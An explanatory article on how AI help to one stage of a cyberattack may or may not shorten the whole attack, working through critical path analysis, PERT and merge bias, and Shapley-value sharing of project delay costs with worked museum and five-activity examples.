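# Where AI assistance shortens an attack: critical path analysis and stage-level uplift

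## What stage-level uplift is and why it may not shorten an attack

Stage-level uplift is the improvement that AI brings to one part of a cyberattack, such as gathering information about a target. AI companies and government institutes measure it to judge how much danger a new model adds. As in any project with several tasks, a large gain in one part does not always make the whole attack finish sooner.

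Suppose six museum staff need ten days to write the labels for an exhibition, and the display cases take 60 days to arrive from abroad. Both jobs start on the same day, and the exhibition can open as soon as both are done. If new software lets the staff write the labels in one day, it saves 54 days of staff work, but the exhibition still opens on day 60.

*Strategies for Recovery and Acceleration*, guidance from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), states that managers can shorten a programme only by shortening its critical path, the longest chain of tasks that depend on one another. GAO's *Ten Best Practices* defines slack, or float, as the time a task can slip before it delays the finish. The nine days the software saved on the labels only increased their slack, from fifty days to fifty-nine. If the staff could not start writing until the cases came, the software would cut the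 project from seventy days to sixty-one, so a tenfold gain on one task would shorten the whole by only 13 per cent.

### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is how much AI changes what an attacker achieves, or the time or cost of achieving it. An uplift figure needs a stated baseline, which is what the same actor could do without the AI system being assessed.

Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares several documents from 2024 and 2025. RAND, a US research institute, counted any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, used the word for the help AI might give bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI seldom used it, and when it did, it meant a change in performance from one model version to the next, with no human in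 the comparison. The word also implies improvement, although a trial can find no effect or a negative one.

Studies differ in the baseline they use to measure uplift as well as in how they define it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a baseline of negligible or no AI use, estimated from threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, instead recommends comparing a model with the tools an attacker already has. The results can be very different. If an attacker already uses last year's model for some stage, this year's may add almost nothing at that stage but still show a large uplift against a no-AI baseline. A no-AI baseline suits an estimate of what AI as a whole has added to cybercrime, but the attacker's existing tools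 are the better comparison for a company deciding whether to release one more model.

It is hard to keep AI out of the control group in an experiment. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, describes the usual control group as people with basic internet access and no AI tools. But search engines now include AI, and participants can use a commercial chatbot after hours. Any AI help the control group gets makes the measured uplift smaller than the true uplift. Cyber trials have the same problem.

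### Four things AI can change

AI can change how long an attack takes, how much effort or money it needs, how likely it is to succeed, and how many attempts attackers make. Publications group these quantities differently.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes capability uplift from throughput uplift. Capability uplift improves skills, so that more people can launch sophisticated attacks. Throughput uplift covers increases in both the speed and the scale of attacks, but one can increase without the other. With 54 days of staff time to spare, for example, the museum might put on more exhibitions each year without opening any of them sooner.

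Murray and colleagues divide risk into the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They call a rise in the probability of success "efficacy uplift", a rise in the number of attacks "volume uplift", and the ability to attack larger, more valuable and better defended victims "target uplift". Attack duration is not one of the four factors, so a faster attack raises their estimate of risk only if it also raises one of them, for example by leaving the same group time for more attempts.

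| What changes | Typical measure | Nearest published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Hours or days from start to finish | The speed part of throughput uplift (Rodriguez and colleagues) |
| Effort or cost | Hours of labour, money | "Cost reduction" for a stage (Rodriguez and colleagues) |
| Probability of success | Share of attempts that reach the goal | Efficacy uplift (Murray and colleagues) |
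| Number of attempts | Attempts per actor per year, times the number of actors | Volume uplift (Murray and colleagues); the scale part of throughput uplift |

A gain in one row can leave another unchanged or make it worse. Time and cost often move in opposite directions. Schedulers call adding resources to finish a task sooner "crashing" it, and GAO warns that this raises costs and may lower quality if less experienced people do the work.

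A task that an AI system rarely completes can still be cheap to complete through repeated attempts. *When Success Rates Mislead*, by the AI security company Irregular, gives the example of a challenge that an AI system solves in 1 per cent of runs, at a dollar a run. An actor who keeps trying will spend about $100 on average to succeed. In general, the expected cost is *c*/*p*, where *c* is the cost of one attempt and *p* is its chance of success. Actual spending varies widely, and a hundred independent attempts give only about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. The calculation also assumes that a failed attempt has no consequence beyond the price of the run, but one that alerts a defender may make the next one less likely to succeed.

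*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a RAND trial in which 157 people attempted security challenges, half of them with AI. On the easiest attack chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for participants with a technical background. Among those who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without it. The speed differences were not statistically significant, and the completion differences generally weren't either. Speed is also hard to separate from success, because the speed figures leave out everyone who failed. If AI helps weaker participants to finish, and they finish slowly, the AI group's average time goes up even though AI helped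 them.

In the extreme case, too few people finish a task for a speed-up ratio to mean much. Participants in that trial almost never solved the harder challenges, even with a chatbot and eight hours to work. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that runs commands by itself, using models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Within a few months, the probability of success on these tasks had risen from close to zero to near certainty, which is capability uplift in DeepMind's terms.

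### Two ways to divide an attack

To identify which part of an attack AI improves, analysts need an agreed list of parts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, names Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain and MITRE ATT&CK among the frameworks that threat models for AI often use.

The kill chain is the older of the two. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, developed it at the defence company Lockheed Martin for organisations facing well-resourced groups whose campaigns last for years. They objected that conventional incident response assumes an intrusion has already succeeded. The chain has seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. According to Lockheed Martin's *Enhancing Cybersecurity with Cyber Kill Chain®*, the model identifies what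 adversaries must complete to reach their objective. It is useful to defenders because they can intervene at each stage.

ATT&CK is a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, began in 2013. It sorts behaviour by tactic (the attacker's aim) and technique (how the attacker achieves it). The October 2026 version has fifteen tactics for enterprise networks (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026): reconnaissance, resource development, initial access, execution, persistence, privilege escalation, stealth, defense impairment, credential access, discovery, lateral movement, collection, command and control, exfiltration, and impact. Earlier studies used fourteen, because stealth and defense impairment have since replaced a single tactic called defense evasion. Anyone comparing results by tactic across years has to allow for this change.

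The tactics are not a timeline, although MITRE prints them side by side in a matrix. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that they have no order and that a single intrusion may not include all of them, because an attacker's aims change during an operation. The kill chain, by contrast, uses ordered phases. Tactics can also recur. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK®*, describe them as tags that an analyst attaches to a technique, which can have several. They give the example of execution, which often accompanies both initial access and lateral movement and so can appear at more than one point in the same operation.

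To work out how long a project takes, a scheduler needs a list of activities, the duration of each, and which activities must wait for others. ATT&CK supplies categories of behaviour, without durations or dependencies. The kill chain adds an order but still no durations. If its seven stages follow one another without overlap, all seven lie on the critical path and none has any slack, so a day saved at any stage shortens the whole attack by a day. The museum's problem cannot arise in that case, but it returns once some work runs in parallel. An analyst who treats the kill chain as a literal timetable therefore assumes, before measuring anything, that time saved at any stage shortens the attack.

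### Three meanings of "bottleneck"

People who study AI and cyberattacks often say that AI matters most where it removes a bottleneck. A bottleneck is a stage that limits the whole attack by slowing it down, increasing the effort it takes or lowering its chance of success, and a different stage may be the bottleneck in each case.

In the museum example, the display cases are the bottleneck in time because they take sixty days, though they involve almost no work. The labels are the bottleneck in effort because they take sixty days of staff time. Suppose the exhibition also depends on borrowing a certain painting, and that owners agree to one such request in five. Writing the request takes an afternoon, so it adds little to the schedule or the budget, but a refusal is the most likely reason the exhibition would not happen.

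Total effort, total duration and the overall chance of success are also calculated differently. Total effort is a sum, so a saving on any task reduces it by the same amount. Total duration is the length of the longest chain, so a saving reduces it only if it shortens that chain, and only until another chain becomes the longest. If every step must succeed and the steps are independent, the overall chance of success is the product of their individual chances. Suppose the museum has a 20 per cent chance of getting the loan and also needs a safety permit, which it has a 90 per cent chance of getting. Its overall chance is 0.2 × 0.9, or 18 per cent. Making the permit certain raises this to 20 per cent, while doubling the chance of the loan raises it to 36 per cent. Every stage therefore affects the chance of success, even though some, like the labels, don't affect the opening date, but the weakest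 stage leaves the most room for improvement.

Published work often uses "bottleneck" without specifying which meaning is intended. Rodriguez and colleagues define a bottleneck as a stage that presents significant hurdles for the attacker, and they identify it by considering the traditional constraints of time, effort, knowledge and scalability together. A stage could therefore qualify because it needs rare expertise, even if an expert can finish it in an afternoon. For testing models, however, they propose separate measures of time to completion, success rate and scalability. Aguirre and colleagues recommend measuring "key bottleneck tasks" where a little uplift could quickly increase the number of successful attacks, which is closest to the sense of a stage that limits success. CSIS leaves the meaning open, but asks evaluators to name the bottleneck that a model removes or weakens and to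 report separately the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise.

The related term "rate-limiting" creates the same difficulty. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* calls a step rate-limiting when further investment in it brings sharply diminishing returns, as when attackers run out of easy targets. The term concerns how often attacks happen and leaves open how long each one lasts. Easing such a step could therefore produce many more attacks without shortening any of them.

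Defenders have less time to respond if AI shortens the time between an attacker's first move and the damage. If AI reduces the effort an attack takes but not its duration, they have the same time to respond to each attack but probably face more attacks. Defenders cannot tell from a single stage's score which of these to expect. This leaves open which stages AI speeds up and how much weight an evaluation of a whole attack should give to a result from one stage.

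## How the critical path method finds the activities that set the finishing time

Two American teams worked out how to find the tasks that set a project's finishing date, starting just over a year apart. *The origins of CPM* (Kelley, Walker and Sayer, 1989) dates the first work to December 1956, when the chemical company DuPont began looking for a better way to schedule construction. The computer maker Remington Rand Univac supplied the mathematics and programs for what became the critical path method. The other team, which worked for the US Navy on the Polaris submarine missile, started in January 1958 and called its method PERT (U.S. Navy, *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1*, 1958). James Kelley and Morgan Walker, who developed the DuPont method, did not hear of PERT until early 1959. They had called the longest sequence of dependent tasks the "main chain", and the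 term "critical path" came from the Navy team.

*Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) describes engineering projects in which each group planned its own work, largely from rough estimates, and nobody could see how the schedules fitted together. When a project fell behind, managers hurried everything at once, which Walker later called "beating the project to death" with manpower.

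### Activities and what they wait for

The activities in a schedule can be as small as typing a report or as large as all the development work behind it. Each one must finish before anything that depends on it begins, so a planner has to split dependent activities that overlap into smaller ones.

Waiting also counts as an activity, so Kelley and Walker entered every delivery in the network alongside the work, as a planner would enter the delivery of the museum's display cases. In their first full test, on the construction of a $10 million chemical plant, the network had 156 design and delivery constraints. Only seven deliveries were critical, and the company's regular schedulers had left three of them off their own list of critical deliveries.

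*Sharing delay costs in stochastic projects* (Gonçalves-Dosantos, García-Jurado and Costa, 2024) uses a project with five activities, small enough to work through by hand. Activities 1 and 3 can start immediately. Activity 2 can start only after activity 1 is finished, activity 4 after both 1 and 3, and activity 5 after activity 2. The expected durations of activities 1 to 5 are 2, 1, 1, 4 and 2 weeks.

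This network has three routes. Route 1-4 takes six weeks, route 1-2-5 takes five, and route 3-4 also takes five. The project finishes only when all three are complete, so it takes six weeks. Large networks have too many routes to list, so the critical path method instead goes through the activities twice, once forwards and once backwards.

### The forward and backward passes

The forward pass finds the earliest time at which each activity can start. An activity has to wait for the last of its predecessors, so the calculation takes a maximum:

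earliest start of *j* = the largest value of (earliest start of *i* + duration of *i*), over every activity *i* that *j* waits for.

Activity 1 runs from time 0 to week 2, and activity 3 from time 0 to week 1. Activity 4 can't start until both are finished, so it runs from week 2 to week 6. Activity 2 runs from week 2 to week 3, and activity 5 from week 3 to week 5. The latest finish is at week 6, so the shortest possible duration of the project is six weeks.

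The backward pass starts from that date and finds how late each activity can finish without moving it. An activity must be done before the first of its successors has to start, so this calculation takes a minimum:

latest finish of *i* = the smallest latest start among the activities that wait for *i*.

Activities 4 and 5 have no successors and can finish as late as week 6, so they must start by weeks 2 and 4 respectively. Activity 2 must therefore finish by week 4, and activity 3 by week 2. Activity 1 is followed by activity 2, which can start as late as week 3, and activity 4, which must start by week 2, so activity 1 must finish by week 2.

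Slack is the latest start minus the earliest start.

| Activity | Waits for | Duration | Earliest start | Earliest finish | Latest start | Latest finish | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | – | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 1 |

Activities 1 and 4 have no slack, so they form the critical path. A week's delay to either one delays the project by a week.

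Activities 2 and 5 share one week of slack. If activity 2 takes a week longer than planned, activity 5 has none left. Kelley and Walker therefore also calculated "free float", the delay an activity can absorb without pushing back the earliest start of the next one. Activity 2 has no free float, while activities 3 and 5 have a week each. Kelley and colleagues recall that subcontractors used to argue over who owned shared slack.

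Both passes take so little arithmetic that a computer of the late 1950s could do them for 3,000 activities in under ten minutes. Kelley later judged that 90 per cent of the approach's value came from drawing the network intelligently and calculating these times and the slack.

### What a faster activity saves

The same network can show what happens when one activity speeds up.

| Change | Route 1-4 | Route 1-2-5 | Route 3-4 | Project | Weeks saved |
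|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 | – |
| Activity 5 takes half as long | 6 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Activity 4 takes half as long | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Activities 4 and 5 both take half as long | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Halving activity 5 doesn't shorten the project, because the project still can't finish until activity 4 is done. Halving activity 4, which is on the critical path, takes two weeks off that activity but only one week off the project, because route 1-2-5 takes as long as route 1-4 once activity 4 is down to three weeks. Cutting activity 4 any further leaves 1-2-5 as the only critical path.

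Shortening a single activity can save at most the difference between the project's length and the length of the longest route that avoids that activity. For activity 4 the limit is one week, because the project would still need five weeks for route 1-2-5 even if activity 4 took no time. The limit for activity 1 is also one week, because route 3-4 avoids it and takes five weeks.

The last row of the table shows that savings do not simply add up. Halving activity 5 saves no time by itself, but it saves a week once activity 4 is faster. There is therefore no obvious way to divide the two weeks saved between the two activities, though cooperative game theory offers rules for sharing a joint result. A test of activity 5 alone, run before anyone had improved activity 4, would also underestimate the time that halving activity 5 could later save.

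### Amdahl's law and purely serial work

If every stage waits for the one before it, the whole project is a single critical path, and a formula from computing gives the effect of speeding up one stage. Suppose a stage takes a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast. Amdahl's law, as Saylor Academy states it, gives the speed-up of the whole as

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If a stage takes 20 per cent of the total time and becomes ten times as fast, the whole process runs 1 / (0.8 + 0.02), or about 1.22, times as fast. If the stage took no time at all, the process would run only 1.25 times as fast, because the other 80 per cent is unchanged.

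The law is named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that using many processors at once had limits. According to HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015), he estimated that about 40 per cent of the instructions in real programs had to run in sequence. He thought programmers might halve this share but were unlikely ever to cut it to a third. He concluded that parallel computing could make programs at most five to seven times as fast, however many processors they used.

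Amdahl's law can mislead when work runs in parallel. Activity 5 accounts for two of the ten weeks of work in the example, so the law predicts a project speed-up of 1.22 if the activity is done ten times faster. The true figure is 1, because the project still takes six weeks. Using an activity's share of the critical path instead gives an upper limit on the speed-up. Activity 4 takes up four of the six critical weeks, so the limit is 2.5 if it is done ten times faster. The project actually goes from six weeks to five, a speed-up of 1.2, because route 1-2-5 becomes the longest.

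Amdahl's law also assumes that the job stays the same size, whereas people with faster tools often take on a bigger one.

### Paying to finish sooner

To decide which activities were worth paying to shorten, Kelley and Walker gave each one a "normal" duration, at which it costs least, and a "crash" duration, the shortest possible regardless of cost. They assumed that the cost rises linearly as the duration shortens from normal to crash. They then looked for the cheapest schedule at each possible project length.

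Suppose that in the five-activity network a week off activity 5 costs $500, a week off activity 4 costs $1,000 and a week off activity 1 costs $1,200. Shortening activity 5 first would not finish the project any sooner, even though it is the cheapest option, because activity 5 is not on the longest route, 1-4. The manager should first buy a week off activity 4, which shortens the project to five weeks. Routes 1-4 and 1-2-5 are then equally long, so saving another week means shortening both. Shortening activities 4 and 5 together would cost $1,500, but activity 1 is on both routes and costs only $1,200. Taking a week off activity 1 shortens the project to four weeks. All three routes then take four weeks, and every activity is critical.

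Paying to shorten activity 4 alone a second time would have wasted money, so a manager following this procedure would never do it. A new tool, however, speeds up whatever it is good at. It may take two weeks off an activity when only the first week shortens the project, or speed up an activity with plenty of slack.

In the chemical plant test, Kelley and Walker calculated that the company could finish two months earlier than its conventional estimate at no extra cost. Finishing another two months earlier would add only 1 per cent to the variable direct cost. They explained that only the critical jobs, about 10 per cent of the total, needed hurrying. The company did not use the team's schedules to run the project, so these savings were only calculated. Kelley and Walker also acknowledged that the first two months saved might reflect errors or padding in the conventional estimate.

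Better evidence comes from DuPont's plant in Louisville, which stopped production for maintenance many times a year. After its engineers adopted the method, the average shutdown fell from 125 hours to 93. Kelley and Walker credited most of this reduction to better analysis and expected that speeding up the critical jobs would cut the average to 78 hours. The size of the effect is uncertain because there was no comparison group and the people reporting the result had invented the method. Still, the result fits the theory, because most of the gain came before anyone had paid to speed up the critical work.

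### When people and equipment are limited

The two passes assume that any activities free to run at the same time can do so. Kelley and Walker acknowledged that a schedule might need more workers than the company had. In one case, their schedule needed 27 mechanics but only eight were available. Rearranging the work for eight mechanics lengthened the critical path by about 20 per cent.

Suppose activities 2 and 4 in the five-activity network need the same specialist. Both are ready to start at week 2, but they can no longer overlap. If the specialist does activity 2 first, activity 4 runs from week 3 to week 7 and the project takes seven weeks. If the specialist does activity 4 first, activity 2 can't start until week 6 or activity 5 until week 7, and the project takes nine weeks.

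Even the better order changes which activities set the finishing time. Activity 2 had a week of slack, but now activity 4 has to wait for it, so halving activity 2's duration would bring the finish forward by half a week. A network that records only precedences would show no saving.

If one person has to do everything, the project takes ten weeks, the sum of all five durations. Halving activity 5 then saves a week, although it saved nothing when there were enough people to work in parallel. A tool can therefore save time for someone working alone but not for a well-staffed team. This affects uplift measurements, because an experiment in which each participant works alone makes the work more serial than it would be for a group.

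Saving labour on an activity with slack can also shorten a project indirectly. If the person who finishes activity 5 early can help with activity 4, some of the saving reaches the critical path. The amount depends on whether that person has the right skills and whether activity 4 would go faster with another worker.

Kelley and Walker advised against handling limited staff by writing the order of work into the network. Three jobs that share a crew can run in six different orders, and choosing one at the outset hides the other five. In a large project, the number of possible orders is enormous. Baker and Trietsch (2019), in *Research Notes for Chapter 16*, cite work by Kelley in 1963 and by Jerome Wiest in 1964 as early treatments of scheduling with limited staff, which became a field of its own.

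### When durations are uncertain

So far every activity has had a single, known duration. The Navy's engineers were developing a missile that nobody had built before, and they could give only a range. PERT therefore asked them for three figures: an optimistic duration *a*, a most likely duration *m* and a pessimistic duration *b*. It estimated the expected duration as

(*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6.

If an activity will most likely take four weeks but could take as few as two or as many as twelve, the formula gives five weeks. It adds a week because the activity could run as much as eight weeks over the most likely time but finish at most two weeks under it. PERT set the standard deviation, a measure of spread, at (*b* − *a*)/6. The U.S. Navy report said that the choice of probability curve behind the formula was "dictated by intuition because empirical evidence is lacking".

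PERT then ran the forward and backward passes on the expected durations. To estimate the chance of meeting a date, it added the variances (squared standard deviations) along the longest path and assumed the finishing time followed a bell curve.

This procedure underestimates how long projects take. Suppose a project has two independent activities that run in parallel, and each is equally likely to take any time from 0 to 10 weeks. Each takes five weeks on average, so PERT gives an expected project time of five weeks. But the project finishes within five weeks only if both activities do, and the chance of that is one in four. The probability that both finish by week *t* is (*t*/10)², so the average finishing time is 6.67 weeks. With three such activities, it would be 7.5 weeks.

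The project's average finish is later than either activity's average finish because a delay in one activity holds up the project, while an early finish in the other does not help it. ENR's *You Can't Always Get What You Want* calls this "merge bias". The bias shrinks as durations become more predictable. If one of the two activities always takes between two and eight weeks, with the same average of five, the expected finish falls to 6.4 weeks.

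PERT's designers knew about the problem. They calculated that if two parallel activities were each expected to take twelve months, with a standard deviation of one month, both would be finished in about twelve and a half months on average. They guessed that the bias across the whole programme might reach a couple of months, but accepted it because the simpler calculation was practical and still identified the critical path. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* describes a real project in which the error was much more serious. According to the study, the bias is large when several parallel paths have similar averages and widely varying durations, and it can lead a manager to believe that the chance of finishing on time is very good when it is very poor.

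Uncertainty also changes how much time an improvement saves. If a new tool halves the duration of one of the two activities that last between 0 and 10 weeks, the expected finish falls from 6.67 weeks to 5.42. The tool saves a week and a quarter on average because the activity it speeds up would often have been the later one to finish. A calculation using only average durations would show no saving, because the other activity would still take five weeks.

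Schedulers therefore ask how likely an activity is to be critical. *Approximating the Criticality Indices of the Activities in PERT Networks* defines the criticality index of a path as the probability that it takes at least as long as every other path. An activity's index is the sum of the indices of all the paths that contain it. Schedulers usually estimate it by simulation, a method Baker and Trietsch trace to Van Slyke's *Monte Carlo Methods and the PERT Problem* (1963). A computer draws a random duration for every activity, finds the longest path and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs in which an activity lies on the longest path is its estimated index.

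In the five-activity network, Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues give activity 5 an exponential distribution with an average of two weeks, so it usually finishes quickly but occasionally takes very long. If every activity took its average time, activity 5 would have a week of slack. With the distributions they specify, however, it lies on the longest path about 23 per cent of the time, and halving its duration would cut the expected length of the project from about 6.5 weeks to 6.1. With fixed durations, as calculated earlier, the saving was zero.

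The index measures how often an activity is critical, which is a poor guide to how much time speeding it up would save. A one-day activity that every route passes through is always critical, but speeding it up can save at most a day.

### How well the estimates hold up

All these calculations depend on estimated durations. Trietsch and Baker (2011), in *PERT 21*, compared estimates with actual durations in two groups of real projects. If managers had used PERT to set deadlines with a 90 per cent chance of success, eight of the nine projects in one group would have missed them. Consistently optimistic estimates were the main reason. Merge bias played no part, because the test added up all the activity times as if the work were serial.

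In the other group, three of the five projects had total times that PERT would have put in the shortest or longest 1 per cent. Trietsch and Baker concluded that PERT is wrong to treat activities as independent. Something that affects a whole project, such as staff productivity, makes all its activities run long or short together, so the errors do not partly cancel out over a long chain of activities as independent errors would.

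They also found that activities' reported durations matched the estimates exactly too often to be a coincidence. Their explanation is that people who finish early often report finishing on time. When that happens, records understate how quickly the work can go, and the activities that follow may not start any sooner.

The two samples are small, at nine and five projects, and both come from one source. But the errors found in them are in the inputs, so improving the forward and backward passes or the simulation would not remove them.

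### Activities that may fail or turn out to be unnecessary

The standard method assumes that every activity must happen exactly once. In research, however, a team may try several designs in parallel and stop as soon as one works. The Navy's report noted that the calculation must then use the shortest of the parallel times instead of the longest. If two alternatives each take between 0 and 10 weeks, the first success comes after 3.33 weeks on average, compared with 6.67 weeks when the project needs both. Speeding up one alternative brings the first success sooner only if that alternative then finishes first.

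Work may also have to be repeated. The two passes cannot handle this, because repetition creates a loop in which an activity would have to come before itself. Baker and Trietsch describe an extension called GERT, in which an activity's outcome determines, with stated probabilities, which activities follow and whether earlier ones must be redone.

An attack can also involve alternatives and repeated attempts, so models that treat attacks as timed networks may need to include more than the order and duration of activities. When failed attempts have to be repeated, a higher chance of success also saves time. If each attempt at a critical activity takes a week and has a 50% chance of success, the activity takes two weeks on average. A tool that made every attempt succeed would cut that average to one week without making any attempt faster.

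## How a joint delay or time saving is divided among activities

The critical path method has no rule for dividing the two weeks saved by halving activities 4 and 5 in the five-activity network. Contractors face the same problem when a joint project finishes late and they must share the penalty. Several groups of researchers have proposed solutions from cooperative game theory, which studies how people can divide a cost or gain they produce together. They wrote mostly about late projects, and about contractors and company departments rather than attackers.

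### Why slack does not settle who pays

Suppose a different contractor carries out each activity, and the client jointly charges the contractors one unit of money per week for any time beyond a 6.5-week deadline. Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues give an example in which all five activities take longer than expected.

| Activity | Expected weeks | Actual weeks | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
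| 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Route 1-4 now takes 7 weeks, route 1-2-5 takes 6.75 and route 3-4 takes 6.5. The project finishes half a week after the deadline, so the contractors owe 0.5. Their overruns total 3.25 weeks, so most of the lost time did not add to the delay.

An activity's planned slack is available only if the other activities run to plan, and here none of them did. If any one of the five activities had overrun alone, the project would still have met the deadline, so by that test no activity is responsible. A second test starts from what actually happened and puts a single activity back on plan. Doing this for activity 1 removes the whole penalty of 0.5. For activity 4 it removes only 0.25, because route 1-2-5 is still a quarter of a week late, and for the other three it removes nothing. The individual effects add up to zero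 on the first test and 0.75 on the second, so neither total matches the penalty of 0.5.

### Averaging over every order

Game theorists avoid this problem by considering every combination of overruns. For any set of activities *S*, they define *v*(*S*) as the penalty that would be due if the activities in *S* took their actual durations and the rest took their planned ones. In this project, *v*(*S*) is 0.5 if *S* contains activities 1 and 4, 0.25 if it contains 1, 2 and 5 but not 4, and zero otherwise.

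The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the best-known rule for dividing such a total in 1953. Imagine that the overruns happen one at a time, in a random order, and that each contractor pays whatever their own overrun adds to the penalty at that point. The Shapley value is each contractor's average payment over all possible orders:

share of *i* = the sum, over every set *S* that does not contain *i*, of [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i* added) − *v*(*S*)].

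*n* is the number of activities, and |*S*| is the number in *S*. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the activities in *S* come before *i*.

Contractor 2 adds to the penalty only if activities 1 and 5 have already overrun and activity 4 has not. This happens in one in twelve orders and adds 0.25 each time, so contractor 2 pays about 0.021. Contractor 5 pays the same because activities 2 and 5 have symmetric roles. Contractor 4 adds 0.5 if activity 4 comes after activity 1 but before at least one of 2 and 5, and 0.25 if it comes after all three. Each case occurs in a quarter of the orders, so contractor 4 pays 0.188. Contractor 1 pays the remaining 0.271.

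Contractor 3 pays nothing, despite an overrun of a full week, because route 3-4 never goes past the deadline.

Shapley showed that his rule is the only one with all four of these properties. The shares add up to the total. Two people who always make the same difference to the total pay the same amount. A person who never makes a difference pays nothing. If the group combines two bills, each person's share is the sum of their shares of the two bills.

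### When the planned durations are uncertain

The calculation so far compares each actual duration with a single planned figure. Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues also account for how uncertain each activity's duration was, by redefining *v*(*S*) as the expected penalty when the activities in *S* take their actual durations and the durations of the others remain random.

The first example has two parallel activities. One could take 0 to 10 weeks and the other 2 to 8. The deadline is six weeks, and both take seven. Both have an average duration of five weeks, so a rule based only on averages splits the penalty of 1 equally. Under the stochastic rule, the contractor whose activity has the wider range pays 0.317 and the other pays 0.683, because seven weeks is a better result for an activity that could have taken ten than for one that could have taken eight at most.

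In the five-activity project, the two rules give these shares:

| Contractor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic rule | 0.271 | 0.021 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.021 |
| Stochastic rule | 0.290 | 0.098 | 0.076 | 0.207 | −0.171 |

Contractor 5 took a week longer than average but still receives money from the others, because activity 5, with its exponential distribution, could have taken far longer. If the other four durations are known and activity 5's is not, there is about a 20 per cent chance that activity 5 will take more than 3.25 weeks and push the finish beyond week 7, by two weeks on average. The expected penalty is then 0.89. When activity 5 turns out to take three weeks, the penalty falls to 0.5, and the rule credits contractor 5 for part of the fall.

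Each activity's share depends heavily on how this project went. Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues simulated 1,000 late projects with the same network. The average penalty was 1.31, and contractor 5's average share was 0.94, far more than anyone else's, because the very long delays usually came from activity 5.

Contractor 3's share of 0.076 comes from how the game treats the expected penalty. This penalty is about 0.4 before any durations are known, but the game by convention gives the empty set a value of zero. The averaging then divides that 0.4 equally among the activities, at about 0.08 each, regardless of their characteristics. *Management of Deterministic and Stochastic Projects* (Gonçalves Dosantos, García Jurado and Costa Bouzas, 2025), the manual for the team's software, describes a second version that divides the expected penalty separately, according to how much each activity's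 random duration contributes to it.

Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues also prove that their stochastic rule is the only one with a property they call balancedness. For any two contractors, if one leaves the sharing arrangement and the duration of that contractor's activity counts as unknown, the other's share must change by the same amount whichever of the two leaves. In the example with two activities, the contractor with the wider range owes 1.083 alone and 0.317 when both take part, a difference of 0.767. The other owes 1.45 alone and 0.683 when both take part, also a difference of 0.767.

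The proof is by induction on the number of activities. In a project with one activity, the only contractor must pay everything. In a larger project, balancedness and the shares in all smaller projects determine the difference between any two shares, and the total then determines each share. The model assumes that durations are independent, but Trietsch and Baker found that this is false for real projects.

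### Other ways to divide the penalty

Brânzei, Ferrari, Fragnelli and colleagues (2002), in *Two Approaches to the Problem of Sharing Delay Costs in Joint Projects*, proposed five rules based on comparing a late project to a bankruptcy, where creditors claim more than there is to share out, and to a tax that people pay according to their means. One rule divides the penalty in proportion to each activity's own overrun. As Gonçalves-Dosantos, García-Jurado and Costa (2020) state it in *ProjectManagement*, contractors 3 and 5 would each pay 0.154 in the five-activity example, and contractors 1 and 4 half as much. Contractor 3 would pay as much as anyone, even though its overrun made no difference. A truncated version caps each overrun at the total penalty, so contractors 1, 3, 4 and 5 would each pay 0.111. These formulas are easy to calculate, but they use the network only to find the total.

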